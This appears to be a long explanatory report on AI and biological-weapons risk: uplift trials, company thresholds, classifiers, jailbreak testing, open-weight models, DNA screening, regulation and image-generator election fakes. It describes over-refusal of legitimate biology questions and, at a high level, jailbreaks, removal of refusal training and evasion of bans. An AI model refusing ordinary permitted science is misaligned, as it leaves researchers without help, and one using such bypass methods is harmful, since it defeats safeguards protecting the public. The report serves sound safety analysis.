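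Most of those students have teachers, classmates to ask and equipment that somebody else maintains, so their success is weak evidence about a person working alone in secret. Active Site's participants are a better guide because they had no teachers. More than half of those without AI completed the first core task, which experts had expected to be hard because it depends on unwritten skill. But only about 6% of all participants finished the core sequence. They had 156 hours, or roughly four weeks of full-time work, which is near the lower end of what Jia and colleagues think a beginner needs to run a full procedure. Some participants may have failed because they ran out of time.

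### Another look at the failures

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' chatbot conversations and laboratory notebooks. Their paper, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), argues that bad advice from the chatbots was a large part of the reason they didn't help.

They focused on the second core task, the only one in which the AI group did worse. It began with a computer-based design step, in which participants had to choose the right combination of parts from a supplied list and a way of putting them together. Participants could solve this step entirely by reading and reasoning, so it should have suited a chatbot well.

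In the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people in the AI group requested parts and 56 of them requested the correct ones, but only 12 completed the task. If those 56 had the right design, the success rate for the practical part was 21%, and poor manual skill seemed to be the main obstacle.

But many of the 56 had asked for several parts, only some of which were correct. The notebooks recorded what each person used in their last attempt. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 27 people used a wrong combination, including the four whom the original analysis had already marked as wrong. Another four had the right parts but used the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did.

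On these figures, 31 people failed at the design step, where tacit knowledge should hardly matter, and 17 failed at the practical work that followed. Practical skill was still a serious obstacle, since more than half of the people with a workable design couldn't carry it out.

The recount may exaggerate the number of design failures somewhat, because it uses each person's last attempt. Someone who started with the right design, failed in the laboratory and then switched to a wrong one would count as a design failure. Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the practical success rate could be "as high as" 41%, since the people who chose a wrong design might also have been worse at laboratory work.

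The chatbots' mistakes should be judged against the results of the internet group, in which 14 of 76 people completed the same task without AI. People with AI made their first requests sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right parts, as Hong and colleagues had already found.

This matters for forecasting because developers can correct a chatbot's mistakes more easily than they can correct a novice's technique. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential errors and handle badly worded questions better. They expect a new trial could find that chatbots help novices more.

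If a newer model had given all 60 people a workable design and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12, or 32% of the AI group instead of 16%. That estimate is probably too high, for the reason Rodriguez and colleagues give. The effect on the whole core sequence would also be smaller, because only 18% of the AI group completed the third core task, which didn't depend on this design step.

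Better models may help with practical work too. A novice who can photograph a puzzling result and get a correct diagnosis needs less experience, though 40% of the AI group in 2025 never uploaded a picture. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 routine tasks in which AI must interpret raw laboratory data, the kind of ambiguous evidence that earlier tests tended to leave out. The test measures what a model can work out by itself, so it can't show whether a novice could act on the answer. The prediction that current models would give novices more help in the laboratory is well supported, but nobody has yet repeated Active Site's trial with those models to check it.

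### Trials with trained biologists

AI developers also test people who already have the practical skills. These trials are nearly all written exercises, and the companies run most of them on their own models. In a 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with doctorates scored about twice as high on a written laboratory plan with the model as with the internet alone. Anthropic ran two more biology trials for Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to selected users in April 2026. Biologists again did significantly better with the model, though none of their plans was fully workable.

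Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, evaluates the model against two thresholds. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to obtain and use known chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the second if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

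Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as if it had crossed the first threshold, but acknowledges that this is difficult to say with full confidence. Active Site's trial suggests that this precaution may overstate how much models of 2025 could help novices in a laboratory. The precaution is still sensible, because waiting for proof would mean releasing the model first.

The company concluded that Mythos 5.1 hadn't crossed the second threshold. It found the model weak at original ideas, poor at strategic judgement and prone to mistakes that only an expert would catch. This conclusion relies heavily on small panels of people assessing work in one another's fields. One exercise, for example, paired five biologists with about five specialists in using AI and gave them 16 hours to work on a problem in defending against engineered diseases.

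Anthropic repeated an exercise of this kind for Mythos 5.2 in November, with 16 participants in each of two scenarios. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5, according to passages quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Thirteen participants in one scenario and 14 in the other said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model.

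Cutting the work from 15 working days to two would save a great deal of time, but nobody did the work without AI for comparison. The 15 days are the graders' guess, and people who have just finished a hard job with a tool may overestimate how much they needed it. The quality of the work was also limited, and no report has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic described the model as highly capable at reviewing scientific literature and analysing data but poor at telling which ideas were new or which details mattered.

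Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the second threshold. He reasonably complains that Anthropic hasn't said what score would have crossed it. He also doubts that this method would detect a sudden improvement before the model came out.

Most people can't use these models in the form the biologists tested. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public version, Fable 5.2, is the same underlying model as Mythos but with strong biology safeguards, and vetted organisations can apply to use Mythos. Active Site's participants also used models without safety classifiers. These trials therefore measure what a model could contribute if its safeguards failed or someone removed them.

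### Should researchers test novices or experts?

Researchers who focus on novices argue that very few people have the training to make a biological weapon, and that this scarcity has probably prevented attacks. If chatbots gave the same ability to anyone with a science degree, far more people could try. A chatbot adds less for experts, who already have most of what they need.

The case for testing experts is that they are much closer than novices to succeeding. They can ask precise questions, notice when an answer is wrong and carry out the procedure. Hong and colleagues suggest this may explain why AI sped up the work of trained researchers in other studies but did little for the novices in theirs. In OpenAI's early study, biologists with doctorates also gained more than three times as much accuracy as students, although neither gain was statistically significant. The real cases that worried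 Anthropic in 2026 also involved trained scientists.

If experts benefit first, trials with novices would reveal the danger late. A company could find no uplift among undergraduates year after year while its models were already speeding up a state weapons programme.

The two sides are partly talking about different dangers. A lone novice would most likely try to copy a known weapon, while an expert team might develop a new one. Anthropic's thresholds roughly follow this distinction. The added danger also depends on how many people in each group would try. A gain of one percentage point among 1,000 would-be attackers adds as many successes as a gain of ten points among 100, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either number.

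In Active Site's trial, participants' experience made no detectable difference to how much AI helped them. But the researchers could check this only for the first core task, and all the participants were close to beginners, so the result doesn't show how much AI would help experts. A more useful trial would test biology graduates and working scientists in the same laboratory as novices.

Such a trial would be hard to run. Experts are expensive and difficult to recruit, and researchers would learn little from giving them the easy tasks that suit novices. A harder task, closer to original research, has no agreed measure of success and could itself produce dangerous knowledge. METR's post, by a co-author of Active Site's trial, argues that researchers should start piloting expert trials now. He reports that the novice trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that good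 staff were harder to find than money. AI companies launched four new leading models while the novice trial was running.

### How strong is the case for worrying?

Some researchers think the evidence does not justify the level of concern. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Aidan Peppin and colleagues, several of whom worked at the AI company Cohere, reviewed the research on chatbots and on specialised biological AI tools. They found much of it was speculative or used immature and poorly documented methods. They concluded that the AI systems of the time posed no immediate biological risk, and called for better studies of future ones.

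Later work has addressed part of this criticism. Active Site's trial had random assignment, independent grading and a publicly registered plan, and its result supports the sceptics more than the companies' written trials do. It showed that a model's high score on a biology test is a poor predictor of what a novice can do with that model in a laboratory. METR says the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

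The evidence that chatbots help with knowledge and planning, by contrast, has grown stronger. When Peppin and colleagues wrote, the best-known trials had found no significant benefit from a chatbot. Several trials since then have found large benefits, both for novices and for biologists with doctorates. It is now hard to argue that a chatbot adds nothing to an internet search, but it is still unproven that chatbots help with the laboratory work needed to make a weapon.

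Researchers have also tested only some of the steps in an attack. Active Site's participants had a working, fully stocked laboratory and practised each task separately. Somebody acting alone would have to set up the laboratory, obtain the materials without attracting attention, produce enough of the agent and release it effectively. The written trials cover more of these stages, but only as plans. But a real attacker might have more time and better models than the participants did. METR says it isn't yet clear whether trials like Active Site's overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI outside the laboratory.

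## How do companies try to prevent dangerous answers, and how well does it work?

Companies use several layers of protection, including the safety classifiers that were missing from several of the biology trials. Together, these layers have made it much harder to get detailed weapons advice from the leading companies' chatbots. They also block many legitimate biology requests, and most have no effect on a model that someone runs on their own computer.

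### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Developers can remove dangerous material from the data before training, because a model can't easily explain something it never learned. They usually run a quick keyword search to find suspicious documents, then run a classifier on only those to save computation. Deciding what to remove is harder, because a paper on vaccines can contain much of what a weapons developer would want to know.

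In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried filtering dangerous information out of a model's training data. This lowered the model's score on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would have scored 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing, without noticeably harming its performance in other subjects. But the unfiltered model wasn't much better than guessing, so the result may not hold for a leading model. A chatbot with web search can also look up some of what the filter removed.

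### Training the model to refuse

During the later training that makes a model helpful, developers also reward it for declining dangerous requests. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) says the company's models should refuse outright to help with a biological weapon. On dual-use subjects such as virology and genetic engineering, they should explain the science in general terms but not give step-by-step instructions or help with failed laboratory work. The aim is to be useful to experts without giving novices enough to act on. This makes sense if novices are the main danger, but it does less to stop trained scientists, who can fill in the missing steps themselves.

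Refusal training adds almost nothing to the cost of an answer. Its main weakness is jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer despite its training. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test of 10,000 generated jailbreak attempts on a version of Claude protected only by its training. Claude answered 86% of them. The attempts included many of the most effective attacks then known, so Claude would have refused far more often if people had simply asked how to make a weapon.

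Refusals have improved since then. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is significantly harder to jailbreak than the previous model and refuses fewer harmless requests. OpenAI has also trained it to be stricter with users the company has flagged as a possible risk.

### Classifiers on requests and answers

A model's training often fails when people deliberately try to get around it, so companies add separate classifiers that check the conversation. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how well these classifiers work.

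Its researchers start with a list of rules, called a constitution, about what to allow and what to block. For example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude then uses the rules to write many example requests and answers, in many languages and styles. The researchers train the classifiers on these examples and on a set of harmless requests, so that the classifiers learn not to block too much.

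In the 2025 version, one classifier checked requests and another checked answers. They reduced the success rate of the 10,000 generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, which could have been due to chance. Running the classifiers took 23.7% more computing power, a considerable expense for a company that checks hundreds of millions of conversations.

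Over two months, 183 people also spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that would get the system to answer all ten forbidden questions in detail. Anthropic offered up to $15,000, and nobody succeeded. But they were testing an early prototype that refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In a public test of the system the following February, nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days. By the end of the week four participants had done so, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

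Participants in the public test had an important advantage over real attackers, because a program told them immediately whether an answer was detailed enough to count. A real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live service it could have fixed weaknesses as people found them.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) introduced a version that needs much less computing power. A simple classifier first checks the model's internal activity, the numbers it already computes while producing an answer. Most conversations go no further. If something looks suspicious, a larger classifier reads the request and the answer together, which helps it catch harmful answers that look harmless on their own. The first check can be oversensitive because a false alarm only triggers the second check, not a refusal.

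| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to attack | 4.4% of 10,000 generated attacks succeeded, compared with 86% without classifiers | Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 0.05% of requests |
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |

Cost and refusals both improved greatly, although the two refusal figures measure slightly different things. The attack results are harder to compare because the 2025 figure comes from a fixed set of generated attacks, while the 2026 figure comes from people trying whatever they liked for about 1,700 hours. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports the 2026 figure as 0.005 detections per thousand attempts. That makes the risk sound smaller than it is, because an attacker who finds one serious weakness can use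 it repeatedly. The more important result is that no tester found a universal jailbreak.

Jailbreaks that get past a safeguard can also make the model's answers less accurate. On a test of advanced science questions, some reduced the model's score from 74% to as low as 32%. Someone who used one to ask how to make a poison could therefore get wrong instructions. The drop varied a lot between jailbreaks, though, and Anthropic expects attackers to find some that reduce accuracy less.

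Britain's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that its testers had found a way past the safeguards of every system they examined. However, the time they needed rose from minutes to hours between two models released six months apart. The extra time discourages casual attackers and gives the company longer to notice persistent ones.

Testing is also becoming automated. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal to build a system that finds at least as many serious weaknesses in the company's chemical and biological classifiers as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic said in October 2026 that it had met the goal, after comparing the system with programmes it had run between April and September. This should help the company find weaknesses before a release. A well-funded attacker could presumably build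 a similar system, but would have to use it against a live service, where thousands of failed attempts would attract attention.

### Watching accounts

Some misuse only becomes apparent over many conversations, so companies also monitor accounts. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how this works. Software or a tip from another organisation flags an account. Investigators review the user's activity, try to identify them, and ban the accounts involved. They use what they learn to improve the classifiers, and sometimes share it with governments and other companies. OpenAI similarly combines automated checks with human reviewers, and may notify the police in the worst cases. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits are partly about where OpenAI set the threshold for notifying them.

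This layer reduces users' privacy somewhat. In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all conversations with its most capable models for 30 days, including those of business customers. It promised not to train on them and to log every time an employee looked at one. Businesses were unhappy, and by September the company had changed its policy. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced a system in which business customers store the records themselves and, by default, do any human review. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the model without any retention. A bank can probably investigate its own employees, but a front company is unlikely to report itself, so the system's effectiveness depends heavily on how carefully Anthropic decides who is eligible.

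Nobody can calculate what share of misuse this monitoring catches, since the cases it misses are unknown. The effect of a ban is easier to see, and it is often small. The biologists' platform that Anthropic banned was back within days, and the Tumbler Ridge attacker opened a second ChatGPT account. Many operators also use several companies' models, so a ban may deprive them of only one tool. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes Anthropic's conclusion from its biology cases that the state actors involved "routinely evade our access controls".

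Bans are probably more effective against people with less money and patience. The number of bans understates how much the investigations help, because each one can also reveal a weakness that the classifiers missed.

### How new models triggered stronger protections

Companies added these layers over time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework first published in 2023, calls for stronger protections as its models gain more dangerous abilities. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model the company released under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

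Anthropic's policy also applies ASL-3 when the company can't show that a model is safely below the threshold for significantly helping novices make catastrophic weapons. Anthropic could show this for its previous model but not for Opus 4, so ASL-3 applied even though the company hadn't established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need it.

Under its ASL-3 safety standard, Anthropic put the classifiers into everyday use, but only to block long, detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It didn't try to hide single facts that anyone can look up, such as the formula of a nerve agent, or to defend against jailbreaks that work on only one question. This was a sensible limit, because a single fact adds little to what an internet search would provide.

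The other half of ASL-3 was meant to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Someone who copied them could run the model without the safeguards. Anthropic introduced more than 100 security measures, including a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. The files are so large that copying them at that speed should take long enough for somebody to notice.

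OpenAI took a similar step two months later. Its framework rates a model as "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training create a biological or chemical threat. In June 2025 OpenAI warned that its next models would probably reach this level. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, a version that can browse the web and run programs by itself, as High. It acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice in this way. It did the same with GPT-5 in August.

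By 2026 Anthropic was no longer satisfied with the narrow approach. When it launched Claude Fable 5 that June, it blocked much more, saying that it had become worried about well-funded groups doing risky research and that the model had become better at real scientific work. In one test, the underlying model outperformed specialised programs at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, although nobody had trained it for the task. The same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus.

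Fable 5 therefore came with classifiers that covered almost all of biology and chemistry. Flagged requests went to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of being refused, and the user received a notice. Anthropic has kept this arrangement for later versions but narrowed it somewhat.

OpenAI's most serious rating so far is for computer security. GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the level above High, because it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released it to the public in September 2026, with stronger protections. Under both companies' frameworks, higher ratings have so far led to more safeguards or restricted access, but neither company has permanently withheld a finished model because of its rating.

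### Five hundred honest requests

Classifiers that block a wider range of requests also stop more honest people. Because malicious requests are so rare, the honest requests a classifier blocks can far outnumber the malicious ones. Suppose one biology request in 100,000 is malicious and a classifier wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others. Out of ten million requests, 100 are malicious, and the classifier blocks about 50,000 honest ones. Even if it catches every malicious request, it stops 500 honest requests for each malicious one. A company that banned everyone whose request it blocked would be wrong 99.8% of the time, so investigators need to look at more than one flag.

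Reducing the error rate to 0.05% would bring the ratio down to 50 to one. Anthropic has reported that rate, but for all of Claude's traffic, most of which is unrelated to biology and very unlikely to trigger the classifier. If biology made up 2% of harmless requests and all the mistakes fell there, a 0.05% error rate overall would mean that the classifier wrongly blocked 2.5% of harmless biology questions. Anthropic's statement that Fable 5 switched to the weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions also covers all users, so a virologist might have been switched far more often than a lawyer.

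Whether 500 to one is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Most people whose requests are blocked lose only a few minutes, while a successful biological attack could kill thousands. But some blocked requests come from people working on vaccines, and blocking a malicious request prevents nothing if the person can get the same answer from another model.

### What scientists complained about

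Biologists noticed the change as soon as Fable 5 came out. Silicon Canals reported that the model couldn't explain what a prion is, a standard topic in biology courses, without handing the question to the weaker model. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* quotes a harsher comment from Behnam Neyshabur, a former principal scientist at the company: "Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can't help you."

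Anthropic chose to block almost all biology requests when it launched Fable 5, and it expected complaints. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everybody by weeks or months. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules with advice from outside experts and retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, test results and schoolwork now mostly go through, but those about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still don't, so Anthropic accepts that Fable isn't yet usable for professional biology or drug development.

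The 85% is a reduction in switches, which isn't quite the same as a reduction in errors, because Anthropic intends to block dual-use research. A vaccine researcher would count many of those blocks as errors too.

Some scientists have turned to other models. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher describes asking two versions of Claude and several open-weight models a question about preparing patients' samples for genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. All the other models answered, and Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist at the University of Birmingham, graded their answers. He gave 85% to the best answers from two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 75% to the older Claude Opus 5. DeepSeek's answer cost five cents, and Claude Opus 5.5's refusal cost about half that.

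This was one question with one grader, so it can't show which model is best at biology, but it illustrates how little a refusal achieves when a good answer is available elsewhere for five cents. The same researcher also found Claude's safeguards erratic. In a single week, Claude refused a question about the structure of DNA and freely discussed the genetics of disease-causing viruses, which suggests that some of the over-blocking did little for safety.

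### Access for vetted professionals

Companies are responding to these complaints by checking who is asking. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, gives approved researchers a version of Claude with looser limits on biology. Its Cyber Verification Program similarly loosens limits on cybersecurity for approved people who defend computer networks. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access, and security teams apply for the one that suits their work. OpenAI also plans what it calls "trusted access" for institutions working on biological defence.

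Knowing who sent a dual-use request helps because it is often hard to tell from the wording whether the request is honest. In the earlier example, vetting removes thousands of honest requests from the pool the classifier has to judge, so the company can be stricter with the rest while blocking fewer legitimate researchers.

Restricting access mainly harms the people who are excluded. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, only a set of American organisations could use it, which left out British researchers such as Quick. Anthropic plans to admit others, but students, small companies and scientists in poorer countries will probably find it harder than a large American drug company to prove who they are.

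Vetting also can't settle the hardest cases, because a real job at a real institute doesn't prove that someone's work is peaceful. An approved user could misuse the model or lose control of their account. The models offered to approved users therefore keep some safeguards, and the companies still monitor their use. The schemes are so new that no one has yet published evidence on whether they reduce misuse or only complaints.

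### Models that people run themselves

Almost every protection described so far depends on the company running the model. When someone uses ChatGPT, the request goes to OpenAI's computers, where classifiers can check it and employees can close the account. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it without any of this. The developer doesn't see the requests, can't ban anybody and can't recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous.

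Downloadable models come with refusal training, but people can remove it with a modest amount of further training. This takes a small fraction of the work of building a model, because refusal training changes the model only slightly and leaves the dangerous knowledge in place.

Filtering the training data is the exception, because it leaves less knowledge to recover. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, a study by the research group EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. For some, they first removed text about dangerous biology. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing required and didn't noticeably weaken the models in other subjects.

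The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on biological texts of the kind they had removed. The filtered models resisted this retraining through 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, or fragments of text. Models protected only by later training could withstand less than a tenth as much.

The result is impressive, but the filtered models could use the missing information when O'Brien and colleagues supplied it in the request. An attacker who already has the right papers could therefore get help in understanding them. The models were also small and weak by current standards, and a much stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. The researchers mostly measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions.

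In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for something dangerous, by deleting individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. The method worked better on larger models, which gives some reason for optimism. On medical text, their largest filtered model performed as if it had received about 7,000 times less training. But their largest model was still far smaller than commercial ones, and medicine is easier to separate from other subjects than dangerous virology is from ordinary virology.

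OpenAI used filtering for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. Its researchers also trained a copy of the larger model to be good at dangerous biology, to see what a capable attacker could do with it. The copy still fell short of the High capability level and was only slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models. This test is much more useful for an open-weight release than counting refusals, but its result applies only to the training methods available at the time. Better methods could make the same weights more dangerous in a few years.

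None of this restrains a developer who chooses not to filter. A person looking for dangerous advice needs only one capable model without protections, so weak safeguards on any good open-weight model limit how much strong safeguards on other models can prevent.

### Checking orders for DNA

Protections outside AI are valuable partly because they work whichever model someone has used. Many biological projects need made-to-order DNA, which laboratories buy from specialist companies. A careful supplier compares each order with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins, and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason for the order. These checks might catch someone even if a chatbot had given them a perfect plan.

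Many of the large DNA suppliers screen orders voluntarily through an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. In the United States, a 2024 federal framework applied only to purchases made with federal research money, and in May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise it. In *Anthropic report* (September 2026), the physician Céline Gounder still listed DNA screening among the gaps in American protection. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have called for stronger screening. It would cost them nothing, but they are right that it protects against people who never use their products.

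A team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in October 2025 that several programs used to screen DNA orders had missed some AI-designed sequences. The team told the software's makers before publishing, and the updated programs caught about 97% of the sequences most likely to be dangerous. Screening doesn't help when a supplier doesn't check its orders, or against weapons that can be made without ordering DNA, including most chemical ones.

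### What the law requires

Until recently, developers could drop any of their own protections whenever they liked. Three new versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect within ten weeks between April and July 2026. Frequent revision may be sensible when models change so fast, but it also shows that a voluntary policy does little to bind the company that writes it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires companies that develop the most heavily trained models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. These risks include expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives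 are in immediate danger. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own plan.

The Act sets no minimum standard for the plan. A company can weaken its plan as long as it publishes the new version and explains why. The maximum fine is also trivial for companies of this size, so the law probably works mainly by making it embarrassing and legally risky for them to act differently from what they say.

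The European Union goes further with its AI Act, which since August 2025 has set rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must test their models, including by attacking the safeguards, and reduce any "systemic risks" they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. An official code of practice names chemical and biological weapons among the risks that developers must consider. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. There has been little time to see how strictly it will use that power.

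California and Europe have some rules against misuse of this kind, so Gounder overstated the problem when she wrote in her article's subtitle that "there are no legal guardrails." But neither set of rules specifies which questions a chatbot must refuse, and consulting federal officials about dangerous abilities is still voluntary for American developers. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know somebody is reviewing the most powerful models for high-end national security risks.

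The European rules also cover open-weight models. Their developers are exempt from some of the paperwork, but if a model is capable enough, they must still assess and reduce its systemic risks. The Commission can fine these developers or order them to withdraw a model from the European market, but it can't delete copies people have already downloaded.

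## Do image restrictions, labels and watermarks work?

Safeguards against fake pictures are much weaker than those against weapons advice. Companies limit what their image generators will make, mark the results as AI-made, and offer tools that check a picture after it has spread. These measures stop some fakes, but they work worst against people determined to deceive.

### Rules on what a generator will make

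Good rules for image generators are hard to write because the same picture can be a joke, a newspaper illustration or a forgery, and the request may look identical in each case. A company can block a request, change it, or check the finished picture before showing it. In 2024, Stability AI mostly blocked requests that broke its rules, while OpenAI also removed politicians' names from some requests before passing them to its generator.

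For *Fake Image Factories*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, DreamStudio and Microsoft's Image Creator with the same 40 requests about the American presidential election. The tools produced election disinformation in 41% of the 160 attempts. Midjourney had the highest rate, at 65%, so the other three averaged 33%. In its full report, the Center (2024) found that the tools were worse at blocking fake scenes of voting than fake pictures of candidates.

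OpenAI said at the time that its safeguards included declining requests for images of real people, including candidates, according to a CNN story carried by the Boston television station WHDH. That August, NewsGuard gave each of three image generators 20 requests based on false news stories. Grok made a usable fake 16 times, Midjourney nine times and OpenAI's DALL-E twice.

The Brennan Center tested newer tools between February and August 2026. In text, the chatbots resisted election conspiracies even under pressure, but they were less accurate on details. *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes the study's finding that half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, told Hendrix that many of the broken links led to government pages the Trump administration had taken down.

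The same safeguards hardly worked for pictures. Ahmed reports that every tool the centre tested produced convincing fakes, including images of a person stuffing ballots into a drop box, a federal memo about millions of ineligible voters and a raid on a voter registration drive. According to Norden, the tools sometimes added government seals or real officials that nobody had requested, which made the fakes more believable.

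The gap between text and pictures probably exists because chatbots can use years of published corrections to answer a question about voting machines. A request for a picture contains no claim to correct, so the system has to predict how the person will use the picture. Some companies also hadn't written a rule against election disinformation. According to Grok's response to the researchers, its list of disallowed activities didn't include it.

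When the Brennan Center repeated its image requests in October, it found significant improvement at one company. According to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026), two others had made convincing fakes easier to create and the rest had changed little. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, the title Ahmed and Doyle (2026) gave these results, is accurate for only two of the six generators.

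Only OpenAI improved. In spring, ChatGPT occasionally made realistic fakes, and its faster and slower modes applied the rules differently. By October, it consistently answered requests about election fraud with cartoons, or refused. A cartoon seems a sensible compromise, because people can still use it for satire but nobody will mistake it for photographic evidence. Meta AI, by contrast, made a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled. Google's Gemini made more realistic pictures than before and no longer put a visible watermark on them.

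### OpenAI's two results in one month

On 28 October, a few days after the Brennan Center praised OpenAI, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that the company's new image generator produced pictures spreading false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of tests.

Both results can be correct even if the two groups tested the same model, because their requests differed. OpenAI released a new image model on 8 September (*Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, 2026), and it was still the newest one in late October, so both groups may have tested it. The Brennan Center's requests concerned the voting process, such as ballot fraud and forged official documents, while NewsGuard's concerned particular candidates. A rule that turns ballot fraud into a cartoon would not prevent a realistic picture of a candidate doing something disgraceful.

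The Brennan Center also measured change by repeating requests it had made in the spring, whereas NewsGuard measured a failure rate at one moment. A company can improve on one set of requests and still fail most of another. The scoring may matter too, because even a cartoon could fail NewsGuard's test if NewsGuard counted any picture that conveyed a false claim.

OpenAI's weak point seems to have shifted from fake scenes of voting to pictures of public figures. In 2024, the main tools were better at protecting candidates than at blocking fake voting scenes, and OpenAI's generator failed only 10% of NewsGuard's tests. In March 2025, OpenAI dropped its general ban on pictures of adult public figures, partly to allow satire and commentary. That change probably caused much of the rise in its failure rate from 10% to 80%, although NewsGuard's requests differed between the two years.

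Results like these go out of date quickly. OpenAI released another image model on 4 November, one week after NewsGuard's test appeared. On 4 December, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (2026) reported that ChatGPT's new generator readily made fake front pages of real newspapers with false claims about European leaders.

Even a rule that works nearly all the time lets many fakes through, because people make so many images. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with the company's models, through ChatGPT, its programming tool and other companies' software. If one in a million of those were a deceptive political fake, that would be 4,000 a week.

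### How the marks work

A company can mark every picture its generator makes instead of trying to judge each request. The mark may be a visible label, a record attached to the file or a hidden signal in the picture.

The main standard for attached records is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others set up in 2021. The generator writes a short record of how it made a picture. It also computes a hash, a string of characters that changes if anyone alters the picture, and signs the record and the hash with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can then use a matching public key to confirm who signed the record and that the picture hasn't changed since. Editing software that supports the standard adds its own signed entry, so the record can become a history of the picture. Some cameras also sign the photographs they take.

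This provenance data is hard to forge, but it is easily lost because it is stored alongside the picture in the file. A screenshot doesn't copy it, and many social media sites discard it when they compress an upload. An intact record is good evidence of where a picture came from. Most genuine photographs have no such record, so you can conclude almost nothing from a missing one.

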